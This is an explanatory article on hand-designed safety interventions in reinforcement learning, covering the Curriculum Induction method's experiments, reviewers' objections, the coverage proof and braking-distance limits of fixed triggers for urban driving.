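# Hand-designed safety interventions in reinforcement learning and their limits on complex tasks such as urban driving

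## What a safety intervention is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing the results. A safety intervention is a safeguard on that process in which someone decides beforehand which situations are dangerous and what should happen when the program gets into one. These safeguards matter most when the program controls something physical, such as a drone or a car, because its mistakes while learning can injure people.

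### Learning by trial and error

The learner in reinforcement learning is called the agent, but "student" is more convenient when there is also a teacher. At each time step, the student observes a *state* (for a car, its position, speed and camera view of the road) and picks an *action*, such as a steering angle. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result, and enters a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward as possible over the whole run, which can mean accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) compares this to a child learning to cycle, who isn't told the correct handlebar angle but learns by wobbling, falling and adjusting.

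Since nobody supplies the right answers, the student has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, which is called *exploration*. In the simplest method, the student picks a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise picks the best action it has found so far. This is harmless in a video game but dangerous in a car. A car that makes ten decisions a second and picks 1% of them at random makes a random move about every ten seconds.

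A policy can be safe by the end of training and still have done a lot of damage along the way. In the experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, was trained without any safeguard. Its running total of safety violations levelled off as the policy increasingly avoided them, but on a road the earlier violations would have been crashes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) require the student to behave safely "not only after but also while learning". An unsafe event during learning is a *training failure*, and interventions are meant to prevent such failures.

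### The task as a constrained Markov decision process

The usual way to write down a task with a safety requirement is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It has states, actions, chance transitions from one state to the next, and a reward. To these it adds a set of unsafe states, $\mathcal{D}$, and a limit $\kappa$ on how often the student may reach them. In the version that Turchetta and colleagues use, the student looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

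$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{I}(s_t\in\mathcal{D})\right]\le\kappa .$$

The left side is the expected total reward over a run of $T$ steps. On the right, $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the state at time $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits to unsafe states. An unsafe state ends the run, so the count is either 0 or 1. Its expectation is therefore the probability that a run ends in failure. With $\kappa=0.01$, the student is allowed to fail in at most one run in a hundred on average.

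Bista gives a more general form, with several costs and a limit on each, so a designer can set a strict limit on collisions and a loose one on battery use. Both forms count safety separately from reward, so a faster route can't make up for hitting someone.

The formula constrains the policy that the search produces, but not the policies that the student tries along the way. Turchetta and colleagues point out that several CMDP methods find a good, nearly safe policy but repeatedly break the limit while searching for it.

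### Why a large penalty is not enough

An alternative to intervening is to subtract a large number $p$ from the reward whenever the student enters an unsafe state, and rely on the student to learn to avoid such states.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild assumptions, any penalty at or above some finite size makes the best policy both safe, wherever safety is still possible, and optimal for the original task. But the theorem applies only to the policy that a successful search ends with, and the researchers say that they do not address how to learn safely.

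Much of deep reinforcement learning is *model-free*, which means the student learns from experience which actions lead to reward, without building a model that predicts what an action will do. Such a student can't learn that hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of $p$ until it has hit one, or done something similar enough. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument. It holds however large $p$ is, because a penalty of a million has the same effect as a penalty of ten on a student that has incurred neither.

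One experiment used three Atari games, each with a stipulated catastrophe. In Pong, it was letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen. A human first blocked every catastrophic action. The blocking then stopped, leaving only a penalty for catastrophic actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one trained with no oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading toward zero.

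The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that stops seeing some kind of example gradually overwrites what it learned from it. Saunders and colleagues checked this in Pong by counting how often a trained agent still attempted the forbidden move. The long-run rate was 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing the randomness from the agent's choices didn't help (the rate was 0.079). Switching off further learning reduced the rate to 0.003, and doing both reduced it to zero. An agent that keeps learning therefore has to make the mistake occasionally to retain what it learned about avoiding it. These are 2017 algorithms playing Atari, and newer ones may well forget less, but the argument about the first mistake would still hold.

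Large penalties also cause practical problems. According to *CSPO* (2026), penalty methods often need coefficients that are large or specific to the problem, which make learning noisier and can leave the agent overly cautious. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises most existing methods for penalising only after a violation, and proposes an adaptive penalty that gives the policy an incentive to stay within the limit beforehand. That should help, but an agent that hasn't learned yet can't respond to incentives.

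### Trigger and response

An intervention consists of a set of *trigger states* and a *response* that follows when the student enters one of them. It doesn't rely on the student having learned anything. The *teacher* is the program or person that watches for the trigger and carries out the response. Turchetta and colleagues write an intervention as $\langle\mathcal{D}_i,\mathcal{T}_i\rangle$, where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of trigger states and $\mathcal{T}_i$ is a probability distribution over states outside that set. Their teacher always responds by resetting the student to a state drawn from $\mathcal{T}_i$. Other researchers use responses such as replacing the student's action, applying the brakes or handing control to a human.

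Turchetta and colleagues start from the example of training wheels. The trigger is a tilt beyond a few degrees, and the response is that a small wheel meets the ground and holds the bicycle up. A parent who can't cycle could fit the wheels just as well as one who can. Similarly, the teacher in reinforcement learning needs to recognise danger and get the student out of it, but doesn't need to be good at the task.

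Aircraft stall prevention has the same two parts. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The trigger is an angle close to that limit, and the response lowers the nose. Turchetta and colleagues cite stall prevention as a system with near-absolute safety, though they give no figures. The case suits a programmed safeguard because engineers understand the physics well and can predict a stall mostly from one measurable quantity, the wing's angle to the air.

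The safety driver in a self-driving car is a less typical intervention because its trigger is unwritten. The human takes over the driving whenever something makes them uneasy. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a real car with all of its exploration on the vehicle and a person ready to take over. An unwritten trigger is an advantage when the road changes. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), another car learned on real routes under human supervision. Takeovers jumped at around 50,000 training steps, when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles joined the scene, then fell again by 60,000. A program with a fixed set of triggers would have needed a new rule for cyclists, but the human did not.

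### What a person has to decide

Take the human out of the driving seat, and everything that the safety driver did by judgement becomes something to specify.

The designer must first define what counts as danger. Saunders and colleagues distinguish poor actions, such as a learner car driving too slowly, from actions that are unacceptable even on the first day of training, such as hitting a pedestrian. They don't attempt a formal definition and leave the rest to the overseer. A program, however, needs a formal definition that describes every *failure mode*, or distinct way the student can cause harm, in terms of what the sensors measure.

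A safety intervention has to come early enough to prevent a crash, and the last moment before the crash is usually too late. Massiani and colleagues distinguish states that have failed from states that haven't failed yet but can no longer avoid it. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 50 kilometres an hour it needs about 12 metres to stop, so if a wall is 10 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car can't avoid hitting it. A useful trigger has to fire before that point, and finding the point takes some knowledge of how the car moves. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that although their teacher needs no model of the environment, whoever designs the interventions may need an approximate, local one. Other failures have no good last moment to intervene. Saunders and colleagues observe that in Pong the mistake that loses a point can lie hundreds of frames back,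 and they expect driving to contain both kinds of failure. Intervening very early doesn't solve the problem either, because a student that the teacher stops at every junction never learns to cross one.

An intervention also needs a response. In a grid-world game, the teacher can return the student to where it was one step ago. That is impossible on a street, where the teacher has to choose an action that is physically possible and safe in that particular spot (braking is safe before a red light but dangerous on a level crossing). The simplest scheme in *Trial without Error* uses a fixed substitute action or a lookup table of them. Another rejects the action and makes the student choose again. A *shield* automates some of this choice by blocking or replacing actions whose risk, computed from a model, is too high.

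Researchers disagree about when the help should end. Some safeguards, like training wheels, eventually hold the learner back. Turchetta and colleagues assume that none of their interventions will be available after training, so they limit how many times the student may be rescued and let the teacher switch safeguards as the student improves. Saunders and colleagues instead train a program to imitate the human's blocking and take over from the human. They keep it running permanently because the student may forget what it has learned. The right choice depends on the safeguard, since a motion-capture rig that prevents collisions in a laboratory is unavailable once the robot leaves, while an automatic brake can stay in the car permanently.

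Last, the designer decides what the student should learn from the event. If a rescue carries no penalty, the student may come to rely on it. Turchetta and colleagues give zero reward for the rescue itself and use the cap on rescues to discourage this reliance. Saunders and colleagues attach a penalty to each blocked action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes a finer version, in which the penalty grows with the size of the correction; by itself, such a penalty encourages safety during training without enforcing it. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses both the human takeover and the moments just before it as training data. The designer must also make sure that the student credits outcomes to the right action. If the student proposes to accelerate, the teacher brakes instead, and the student credits the safe outcome to its own proposal, it learns that accelerating was safe.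 Bista therefore insists that value estimates use the executed action, not the proposed one.

### One reader's remark

A designer has to settle these matters separately for each danger, and can only do so for dangers they have thought of. A reader of the Turchetta paper made this point in a short 2021 note on a personal site, also titled *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*. The reader finds the results convincing and writes that the only requirement is that the teacher has "prior knowledge about all the modes of ...". The reader then adds that designing interventions by hand can be "tedious on more complex tasks such as urban driving".

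That is one reader's remark, made without an experiment or an estimate of how many interventions a city would take. The paper under review did not test its method on driving. Four years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had made a stronger claim in a footnote, that hand-coding a program to recognise and prevent dangerous actions doesn't scale to domains where accidents are diverse. The footnote has no evidence of its own, so the idea remains a plausible hunch.

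The remark also contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the teacher must know *all* the failure modes, so a single omission leaves a gap in the protection. The second is that the work is "tedious", which does not mean it is impossible. Evidence is needed to establish whether the first claim is true, how much work the second involves on real streets, and how much of that work a model, a human driver, the student's own data or a simulator could take over.

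## A teacher that chooses among fixed interventions

The 2021 remark about urban driving concerned Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR), a method from Turchetta and colleagues. People still have to write the interventions, but a program called the teacher learns the order in which a student should train under them, much as parents judge when a child is ready to cycle without training wheels.

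### How an intervention changes the student's task

The teacher receives a finite list of interventions before training starts. It can't add to the list, change what triggers an intervention or create a new reset. At each stage of training, it picks one intervention and uses it for the whole stage.

That choice changes the task the student faces. Write $\mathcal{P}(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Under intervention $i$, with trigger states $\mathcal{D}_i$ and reset distribution $\mathcal{T}_i$, the student experiences

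$$\mathcal{P}_i(s'|s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{P}(s'|s,a) & \text{if } s\notin\mathcal{D}_i\\ \mathcal{T}_i(s'|s) & \text{if } s\in\mathcal{D}_i.\end{cases}$$

An intervention changes nothing outside its trigger states. In a trigger state, the student's action has no effect, and the reset determines the student's next state. Each intervention therefore creates its own CMDP. The student doesn't need to be told where the triggers are, because it finds them when the teacher moves it.

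Because a rescue costs no reward, CISR caps the number of rescues to stop the student from relying on them. The cap is a second limit, next to the one on unsafe states:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{I}(s_t\in\mathcal{D}_i)\right]\le\tau_i .$$

The tolerance $\tau_i$ is the maximum average number of rescues per run that the finished policy may need. A tolerance of 0.1 allows one rescue in ten runs, and a tolerance of 0 allows none. A beginner that exceeds the limit is still rescued every time.

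The student learns to respect the limit through a penalty on each rescue. An inner loop trains the policy on the reward minus this penalty, using proximal policy optimisation, a common learning algorithm. An outer loop raises the penalty for as long as the student needs more help than the limit allows. This is a penalty method, but the events it penalises are harmless, so the student can trigger a hundred rescues and learn from all of them.

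### How the teacher learns the order

In the general version of CISR, the teacher can base its choice on everything it has observed about a student. The experiments use a much simpler rule. The teacher works through a sequence of interventions with at most $K$ switches. Before a switch, it tests the student's current policy under the current intervention and measures two quantities: the average total reward $R$, and the rate $V$ at which the student exceeds its limit on rescues. It moves to the next intervention when

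$$R\ge\omega_1\quad\text{and}\quad V\le\omega_2 .$$

A sequence with $K$ switches contains $K+1$ interventions. The teacher learns two thresholds for each switch and one number to identify each intervention, for a total of $3K+1$ numbers, or four with one switch and seven with two. The student keeps its policy and its predictions of future reward after each switch.

CISR tunes these numbers over a series of students, because each student's final score is known only after its training ends. It picks values for the numbers, trains a student from scratch under the resulting curriculum, measures how well the finished policy performs, and uses that score to choose the next values.

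For that last step it uses GP-UCB, a Bayesian optimisation algorithm. The algorithm fits a smooth statistical surface to the scores so far, with an error band that is wide where there have been few trials. It next tries the setting where the top of the band is highest, either because the predicted score is high or because few trials have been run nearby. This suits problems with few parameters and trials that take a lot of computation, and here every trial is a complete training run. If each intervention on the list is safe by itself, using them in any order is also safe, so a bad curriculum wastes training time but causes no harm.

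The teacher learns only those $3K+1$ numbers. People supply the trigger states, resets, tolerances and number of switches, and they decide to monitor reward and rescues. The 2021 note also describes the interventions as fixed and specified beforehand, with only their sequence left to optimise.

Because CISR applies only one intervention at a time, each has to cover every danger by itself. For a car, each intervention's set of trigger states would have to cover pedestrians, red lights, cyclists and everything else, though later interventions might do so more loosely. The designer would therefore have to specify the full list of dangers once per intervention, but could presumably reuse much of the work.

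### Frozen Lake

The first test was Frozen Lake, a game on a 10-by-10 grid in which the student has to reach a goal without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways the other 20%. Reaching the goal earns 6 points, each step that doesn't reach it loses 0.01, and falling in ends the run. Turchetta and colleagues made the game harder than the standard version by placing many obstacles and by showing the student a picture of the whole map instead of its own position.

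They wrote three interventions:

- **Soft reset 1** acts one tile from the water and puts the student back where it was a step earlier. Its tolerance is 0.1.
- **Soft reset 2** does the same from two tiles away, also with a tolerance of 0.1.
- **Hard reset** has the same trigger states as soft reset 1, but sends the student back to the start. Its tolerance is 0.

The teacher could switch twice. It tried ten random settings of its seven numbers and then twenty that GP-UCB proposed, each on one student, so tuning used 30 students. The researchers then trained ten new students under each curriculum for 110,000 steps and tested them with no teacher present. They repeated the tuning and testing three times, with these average results:

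| Training | Success without the teacher | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset 1 throughout | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset 2 throughout | 82.7% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |
| Bandit curriculum | 57.4% | 0 |
| Hard reset throughout | 0.0% | 0 |

No supervised student fell in during training under any curriculum, while unsupervised students fell in about once every 36 steps. The safety therefore came entirely from the hand-written triggers and resets, and the curriculum affected only how much the students learned.

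Students under the hard reset learned nothing useful because the reset kept them from ever finding the goal. A beginner moves more or less at random, and to see the 6-point reward even once, it had to cross the slippery map without touching any tile next to the water. Touching one sent it back to the start. Unsupervised students could explore more easily because only the water itself stopped them.

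The soft resets had the opposite fault. A mistake set the student back only one step, so it could blunder along the shore until it reached the goal, and it soon learned the way. It then stopped improving because mistakes that would mean a fall on the real lake still had little consequence in training. The tolerance may have contributed, since a policy could meet it while needing rescue in one run out of ten, and some of those rescues would be falls without the teacher.

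The tuned curriculum began with a soft reset and switched to the hard one after the student had learned the way. The hard reset was useless for a beginner, but it helped an advanced student because being sent back to the start made a near miss almost as bad as a fall.

The bandit curriculum, an older method, tries out the interventions afresh on each student. It uses part of every student's training to find out what CISR has already learned from earlier students.

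### Lunar Lander

The second test, Lunar Lander, is closer to controlling a physical machine. The student pilots a spacecraft by firing its main engine or one of two side engines, or by doing nothing. It observes its position, speed, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground, but not its height above the ground. The terrain changes with every run, except for a flat landing pad in the middle, so the student can be sure of landing safely only on the pad.

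Both interventions have the same structure. Over the pad, the teacher steps in if the craft descends too fast or tilts too far for its height. Elsewhere, it steps in when the craft drops below a funnel-shaped boundary that leads down to the pad. The height of this boundary is $a(x-0.2)$, where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the centre and 0.2 is the edge of the pad. The "Narrow" intervention uses $a=20$ and the "Wide" one uses $a=0.5$. At 0.1 beyond the edge of the pad, the teacher therefore steps in below a height of 2 under Narrow, but only below 0.05 under Wide. Whenever it steps in, the teacher stops the craft, levels it and moves it to a safe position.

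Drawing this funnel took a good deal of knowledge about the task. The designers had to know that the pad was the only reliably safe ground, and how speed and tilt should relate to height. As a side effect, the safeguards caught beginners so often that few runs ended naturally, so the researchers added a 500-step time limit in training and a 100-point penalty for reaching it.

The teacher could switch once. Results in this game are noisy, so the researchers scored each setting of the teacher's four numbers on a class of ten students. The table gives the success rate after training, followed by the average number of failures during training. The two right-hand columns show results for a different kind of student from the one used in tuning.

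| Training | Standard student | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 88.4%; 1.6 | 86.7%; 2.95 | 92.2%; 2.2 |
| Narrow throughout | 72.4%; 1.0 | 65.1%; 1.2 | 83.3%; 1.3 |
| Wide throughout | 81.4%; 3.4 | 75.1%; 4.05 | 67.4%; 4.0 |
| No teacher | 90.1%; 1,228.8 | 85.5%; 1,651.9 | 92.4%; 1,368.1 |

The tuned curriculum starts with Narrow and ends with Wide. Narrow confines the craft to something like a vertical shaft above the pad, where the student learns quickly but never flies through most of the sky. Under Wide, the student encounters more situations but learns more slowly.

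The gap between 88.4% and 90.1% doesn't mean much. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three separately tuned teachers, the tuned curriculum averaged 89.2%, compared with 88.5% for training without a teacher. But training failures differed by more than 700 to 1, and that gap appeared in every repetition.

The funnel and the limits on speed and tilt still let through 1.6 failures per 1.5 million steps of training, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that interventions like these can't guarantee absolute safety. The finished policy is a bigger worry, because students failed 10.5% of their landings once the teacher was gone, compared with 7.9% for students that never had a teacher. CISR made training far safer, but the resulting policy was about as dangerous as one trained the ordinary way. A self-driving car with that record could never go on the road without its safeguards.

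The curriculum transferred well to students with noisy sensors and to students with a smaller network, which had one hidden layer instead of two. In the noisy-sensor experiment, the error in the student's position had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pad's width, while the teacher kept accurate readings, such as a motion-capture rig could provide. The researchers did change the training setup for these students, giving them a third more training and letting the penalty for rescues rise higher. Both experiments kept the original game and interventions, so they didn't test whether a curriculum would help with a different task.

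### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published reviews alongside the paper in which the reviewers question what the results leave out. According to the meta-review, all the reviewers supported acceptance after discussion, though all had at least minor concerns.

One reviewer objected that the comparisons leave out the students used for tuning. On Frozen Lake, the 30 tuning students took 3.3 million steps, against 110,000 for a single student without a teacher. On Lunar Lander, the researchers tried four initial settings and ten more from GP-UCB, with ten students each, for a total of 140 students and 210 million steps.

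The number of accidents is less alarming. Students who trained under a single Lunar Lander intervention failed between 1.0 and 3.4 times each. At that rate, 140 tuning students would fail roughly 140 to 480 times in total during training, which is still less often than one unsupervised student fails.

But scoring the students causes more accidents. The full method includes a safe intervention under which the teacher can evaluate a student. The experiments skip it and score each student in the original game, with no protection, on the grounds that its training is over. The training-failure counts exclude these runs, but with real vehicles, crashes in them would matter as much as any others. Another reviewer wanted the authors to discuss the fact that the first students fare worse than later ones, and whether this would raise ethical questions in real life.

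Turchetta and colleagues suggest ways to spread the effort of training a teacher. A teacher could learn its curriculum in simulation and apply it to physical machines, or learn it on robots with one set of sensors and reuse it on robots with another. The transfer results give the second idea some support, but they come only from a game.

The same reviewer also doubted that the tuning was necessary. With only one or two switches, a simple rule such as changing the intervention at regular intervals might work as well, and the paper hadn't tested one. The authors replied by comparing the teacher with a method that learns its curriculum on a single student, pointing to the number of possible sequences, and showing in a figure that the teacher improved from one student to the next. The reviewer welcomed the comparison but noted that the search might be easy because a large share of the possible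 curricula work well.

That doubt seems reasonable. Two interventions and one switch allow only four sequences on Lunar Lander, and two of those never change the intervention. The winning curricula in both games also start with the safeguard that makes the task easiest to learn and finish with the one most like having no safeguard. A designer could have guessed that order, though the thresholds for switching are harder to guess.

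Other reviewers thought the tasks too small for the paper's claims. One wrote that a convincing implementation in a more complex domain, such as autonomous driving, would help a lot. Another noted that every result came from simulation, although the method's appeal is that it can learn safely in the real world. A third thought such safety controllers would be very hard to engineer by hand without intimate knowledge of the task, and asked how a designer who doesn't know the environment's dynamics could define the triggers. This reviewer later wrote that the authors' response had addressed most of the concerns, but still wanted to see more interventions.

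The published paper's conclusion calls the teacher's rule "quite simplistic" and suggests that a richer one would probably need a measure of how similar two interventions are and ways to tune with fewer students.

### Simple schedules in a re-implementation

In *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, Sextro and Loos tested the kind of simple rule the reviewer had in mind. They rebuilt the Frozen Lake experiment and added a slightly larger map called Frozen Smiley. They tried two schedules on both maps, neither of which requires measuring the student's progress.

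The first, "Back", moves the student back a fixed number of steps whenever it enters a trigger state. The second, "Incremental", makes the reset longer as training goes on. In stage $n$ it moves the student back $\lceil n/2^x\rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $x=2$, that is one step in the first four stages, two in the next four, and so on. The success rates for ten students per schedule were:

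| Training | Frozen Lake | Frozen Smiley |
|---|---|---|
| Back (6 steps; 8 on Smiley) | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Incremental ($x=2$; 4 on Smiley) | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Soft reset 1 throughout | 82.0% | 59.7% |
| Trained curriculum | 74.3% | 87.9% |
| Bandit curriculum | 65.9% | 39.8% |
| No teacher | 64.1% | 74.1% |
| Hard reset throughout | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Again, no supervised student had an accident in training, while unsupervised students averaged 3,672.6 failures on the first map and 2,453.4 on the second.

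These results appear to support the reviewer's view that the learned curriculum is unnecessary, but the comparison is not clean. The trained curriculum reached 74.3% in the re-implementation, compared with 96.0% in the original experiments, where three separate tunings agreed to within about half a percentage point. In the re-implementation it even did worse than soft reset 1, one of the interventions it could choose from. Something evidently went less well the second time, and no schedule in the re-implementation matched the original 96.0%. Sextro and Loos also tuned the length of the Back reset by trying every value from one to nine, and the best value changed with the map.

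The methods also had different interventions available to them. Back never switches between interventions, and the one it uses, a six-step reset, wasn't on the trained teacher's list. This reset probably works well because it penalizes a mistake while letting the student keep most of its progress towards the goal. If so, one good hand-written reset helped the students more than a learned sequence of worse ones. That shifts credit from the part of CISR that a program learns to the part that people design, and makes it less likely that the learned part would save work.

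An intervention has a trigger and a reset, and Sextro and Loos found the trigger harder to define. On a grid, a designer can count tiles to the nearest hole. There may be no such simple distance when positions are continuous or the student observes only part of its surroundings, and they give a car-racing game as an example. A trigger can also be too cautious. On the Frozen Smiley map, triggers that extend two tiles from the danger stop the student from completing the task, and relaxing them may mean accepting some failures during training. This is their judgement from building two grid worlds, and they didn't measure the effort involved. It is consistent with the method's structure, since none of the teacher's seven numbers on Frozen Lake moves a trigger.

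### A later method without triggers

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, describe CISR as the closest existing method to their own, Simmer. Simmer has no trigger states and no resets. It gives the student a safety budget, the total amount of unsafe behaviour allowed in a run, and shows the student how much remains. Training starts with a strict budget and loosens it towards the intended one. In one set of experiments, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. An automatic controller can tighten the budget again if the student starts exceeding it.

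In their view, the main difference is that CISR trains its teacher beforehand, while Simmer adjusts the budget during a single student's training. They recommend Simmer for a new task that little is known about, and CISR when a rule for choosing constraints can carry over from another task. They also suggest that resets like those in CISR could improve Simmer.

Simmer doesn't require the designer to write triggers, but Sootla and colleagues report that a burst of violations early in training is inevitable with their approach. A stricter starting budget makes the burst smaller but doesn't remove it, and they see no way to deal with the rest without assuming more about the environment. Hand-written triggers are one such assumption, and on Frozen Lake they prevented every fall, starting from the first step of training.

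## Why every failure mode must be known in advance

Turchetta and colleagues prove that a student can't fail during training if the triggers meet a certain condition, which explains the lack of falls on Frozen Lake. The condition also shows what a designer has to know beforehand. A second proof concerns the student's policy after the teacher is removed.

### The coverage condition

With $\mathcal{D}$ again standing for the unsafe states and $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the trigger states, the coverage condition is

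$$\mathcal{D}\subseteq\mathcal{D}_i\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{P}(s'|s,a)=0\ \text{ for all } s\notin\mathcal{D}_i,\ a\in\mathcal{A},\ s'\in\mathcal{D}.$$

Every unsafe state is a trigger state, and no action can take the student from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one in a single step. Turchetta and colleagues compare the triggers to a blanket over the danger. On Frozen Lake, the triggers are the water and the tiles next to it. The student moves one tile at a time, so it can't get from open ice to water without first landing on one of those tiles.

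If the condition holds, the student never enters an unsafe state during training. To prove this, suppose that the student is in a safe state $s$, and consider the two possibilities:

1. $s$ is not a trigger state. The teacher does nothing, so the ordinary transitions apply, and by the second half of the condition none of them leads into $\mathcal{D}$.
2. $s$ is a trigger state. The teacher resets the student, and by definition a reset lands outside $\mathcal{D}_i$. Since $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains all of $\mathcal{D}$, the student also lands outside $\mathcal{D}$.

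The next state is safe in both cases, and the same argument applies to every later step, so a run that starts in a safe state stays safe.

This argument doesn't depend on the student's policy, so the result holds for a student that moves at random and even for one that heads straight for the water.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that every rescue works within one time step. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that many of the interventions amount to teleporting the student, although the paper requires the teacher to obey the environment's dynamics. The same reviewer called it a strong assumption in practice that the teacher can always save the student. Another reviewer complained that the paper assumes the coverage condition for all its interventions without discussing whether that condition is feasible.

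### Safety after the teacher leaves

The other result, which Turchetta and colleagues call eventual safety, combines the task's limit $\kappa$ on failures with two limits that apply in training: the tolerance $\tau_i$ for rescues, and a limit $\kappa_i$ on failures that happen despite the teacher. All three are averages per run. If

$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa,$$

then any policy that keeps to the two limits in training also keeps to $\kappa$ without the teacher.

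The proof divides the runs of such a policy into those that reach a trigger state and those that never do. The teacher changes nothing before a trigger state, so runs that reach one are as common without the teacher as with it, and they make up at most a fraction $\tau_i$ of all runs. In the worst case, all of them end in failure once the teacher is removed. Removing the teacher doesn't affect the remaining runs, which contribute at most $\kappa_i$ failures per run. With $\tau_i=0.008$ and $\kappa_i=0.002$, the policy fails in at most one run in a hundred.

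Even with perfect coverage, this guarantee allows the student to fail in up to one run in ten under the soft resets on Frozen Lake, which had a tolerance of 0.1. It also holds only if the student has found a policy that keeps to the limits, and Turchetta and colleagues assume that training lasts long enough for that.

The $\kappa_i$ term accounts for unsafe states that have no trigger. One reviewer objected to the submitted version of this result because a student could avoid every trigger state and still reach an unsafe state.

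### A danger that nobody listed

Both results cover only $\mathcal{D}$, which the designer specifies, so the proofs remain correct even when the student fails in a way the designer left out. Suppose the designer of a self-driving car lists collisions and red lights but forgets about flooded roads. If the student drives into a flooded underpass, no trigger fires, because none exists for deep water, and the failure count stays at zero, because the flood isn't in $\mathcal{D}$. The student also receives no penalty, so it may learn to prefer the underpass if that route is shorter.

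If the designer overlooks a failure mode, no intervention rescues the student from it. The student also gets no signal for learning to avoid the danger, and the designer gets no record of it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* isn't unusual in this respect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter with a programmed manoeuvre that takes over whenever it flies too close to the ground. According to the paper, such hard-coding works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, but is unlikely to be feasible for more autonomous agents in complex domains. The paper offers this as a judgement and doesn't test it experimentally, though the coverage proof gives reason to expect that hard-coding works when every failure is known in advance.

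### States from which it is too late

A designer who has listed every unsafe state must still work out when it becomes too late to prevent each failure.

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines these as states from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever it does next. Whether a state belongs to this set depends on how the robot and the obstacles move. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) works through the simplest case, in which a point with limited braking moves along a line towards an obstacle. At very low speed, a collision is inevitable only if the point is practically touching the obstacle. The distance it needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. In two dimensions the robot may be able to swerve, which makes the set of inevitable collision states much harder to work out. LaValle wrote that there was no practical way to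 determine accurately whether a given state belongs to it.

Control engineers approach the problem from the other end, by starting with the failures and working backwards. In discrete steps, the calculation is

$$\mathcal{B}_0=\mathcal{D},\qquad \mathcal{B}_{k+1}=\mathcal{B}_k\cup\{s:\text{for every action, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{B}_k\}.$$

A disturbance is anything the controller doesn't choose, such as a gust of wind or another driver's steering. $\mathcal{B}_1$ adds the states that are one step from disaster whatever the controller does, $\mathcal{B}_2$ adds those two steps away, and so on.

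Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the continuous version as a game in which one player steers away from the unsafe set and the other steers towards it. In their example, two aircraft are unsafe when they come within five miles of each other. The *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the second player can force that outcome at the end of a given period, however well the first flies. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which the second player can force it at some moment during the period, which is usually what matters for safety. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses essentially the same definition of the tube. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, connected the two lines of work by computing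 inevitable collision states this way, and gave an example algorithm for surroundings that don't move.

The calculation also produces the best avoiding action, which could serve as the response. But it requires equations for how the system moves, and the standard method solves them on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 values per variable, three variables require a million grid points and six require a trillion. Bansal and colleagues review ways to split some systems into smaller pieces.

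A teacher with a single response needs an even larger margin. If the car can still avoid an obstacle by swerving but no longer by braking, a teacher that can only brake is already too late. The coverage condition therefore has to hold with $\mathcal{D}$ replaced by the larger set of all states from which the teacher's response would fail.

### A car, a wall and a wet road

A car travels at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle. The teacher's response is to brake. Assume a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes act, and braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. With speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and braking $b$, the car needs

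$$d=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2b}=6.9+12.1\approx 19\text{ metres}.$$

A designer might therefore write a trigger that fires 19 metres from any obstacle. The next table shows how that trigger performs in other conditions. The braking figures are assumed round numbers, and those for wet and icy roads represent poor grip in general.

| Conditions | Distance needed | Result with the 19-metre trigger |
|---|---|---|
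| 50 km/h, dry, braking at 8 m/s² | 19 m | Stops just in time |
| 60 km/h, dry, braking at 8 m/s² | 26 m | Hits at about 37 km/h |
| 50 km/h, wet, braking at 4 m/s² | 31 m | Hits at about 35 km/h |
| 50 km/h, ice, braking at 1 m/s² | 103 m | Hits at about 47 km/h |

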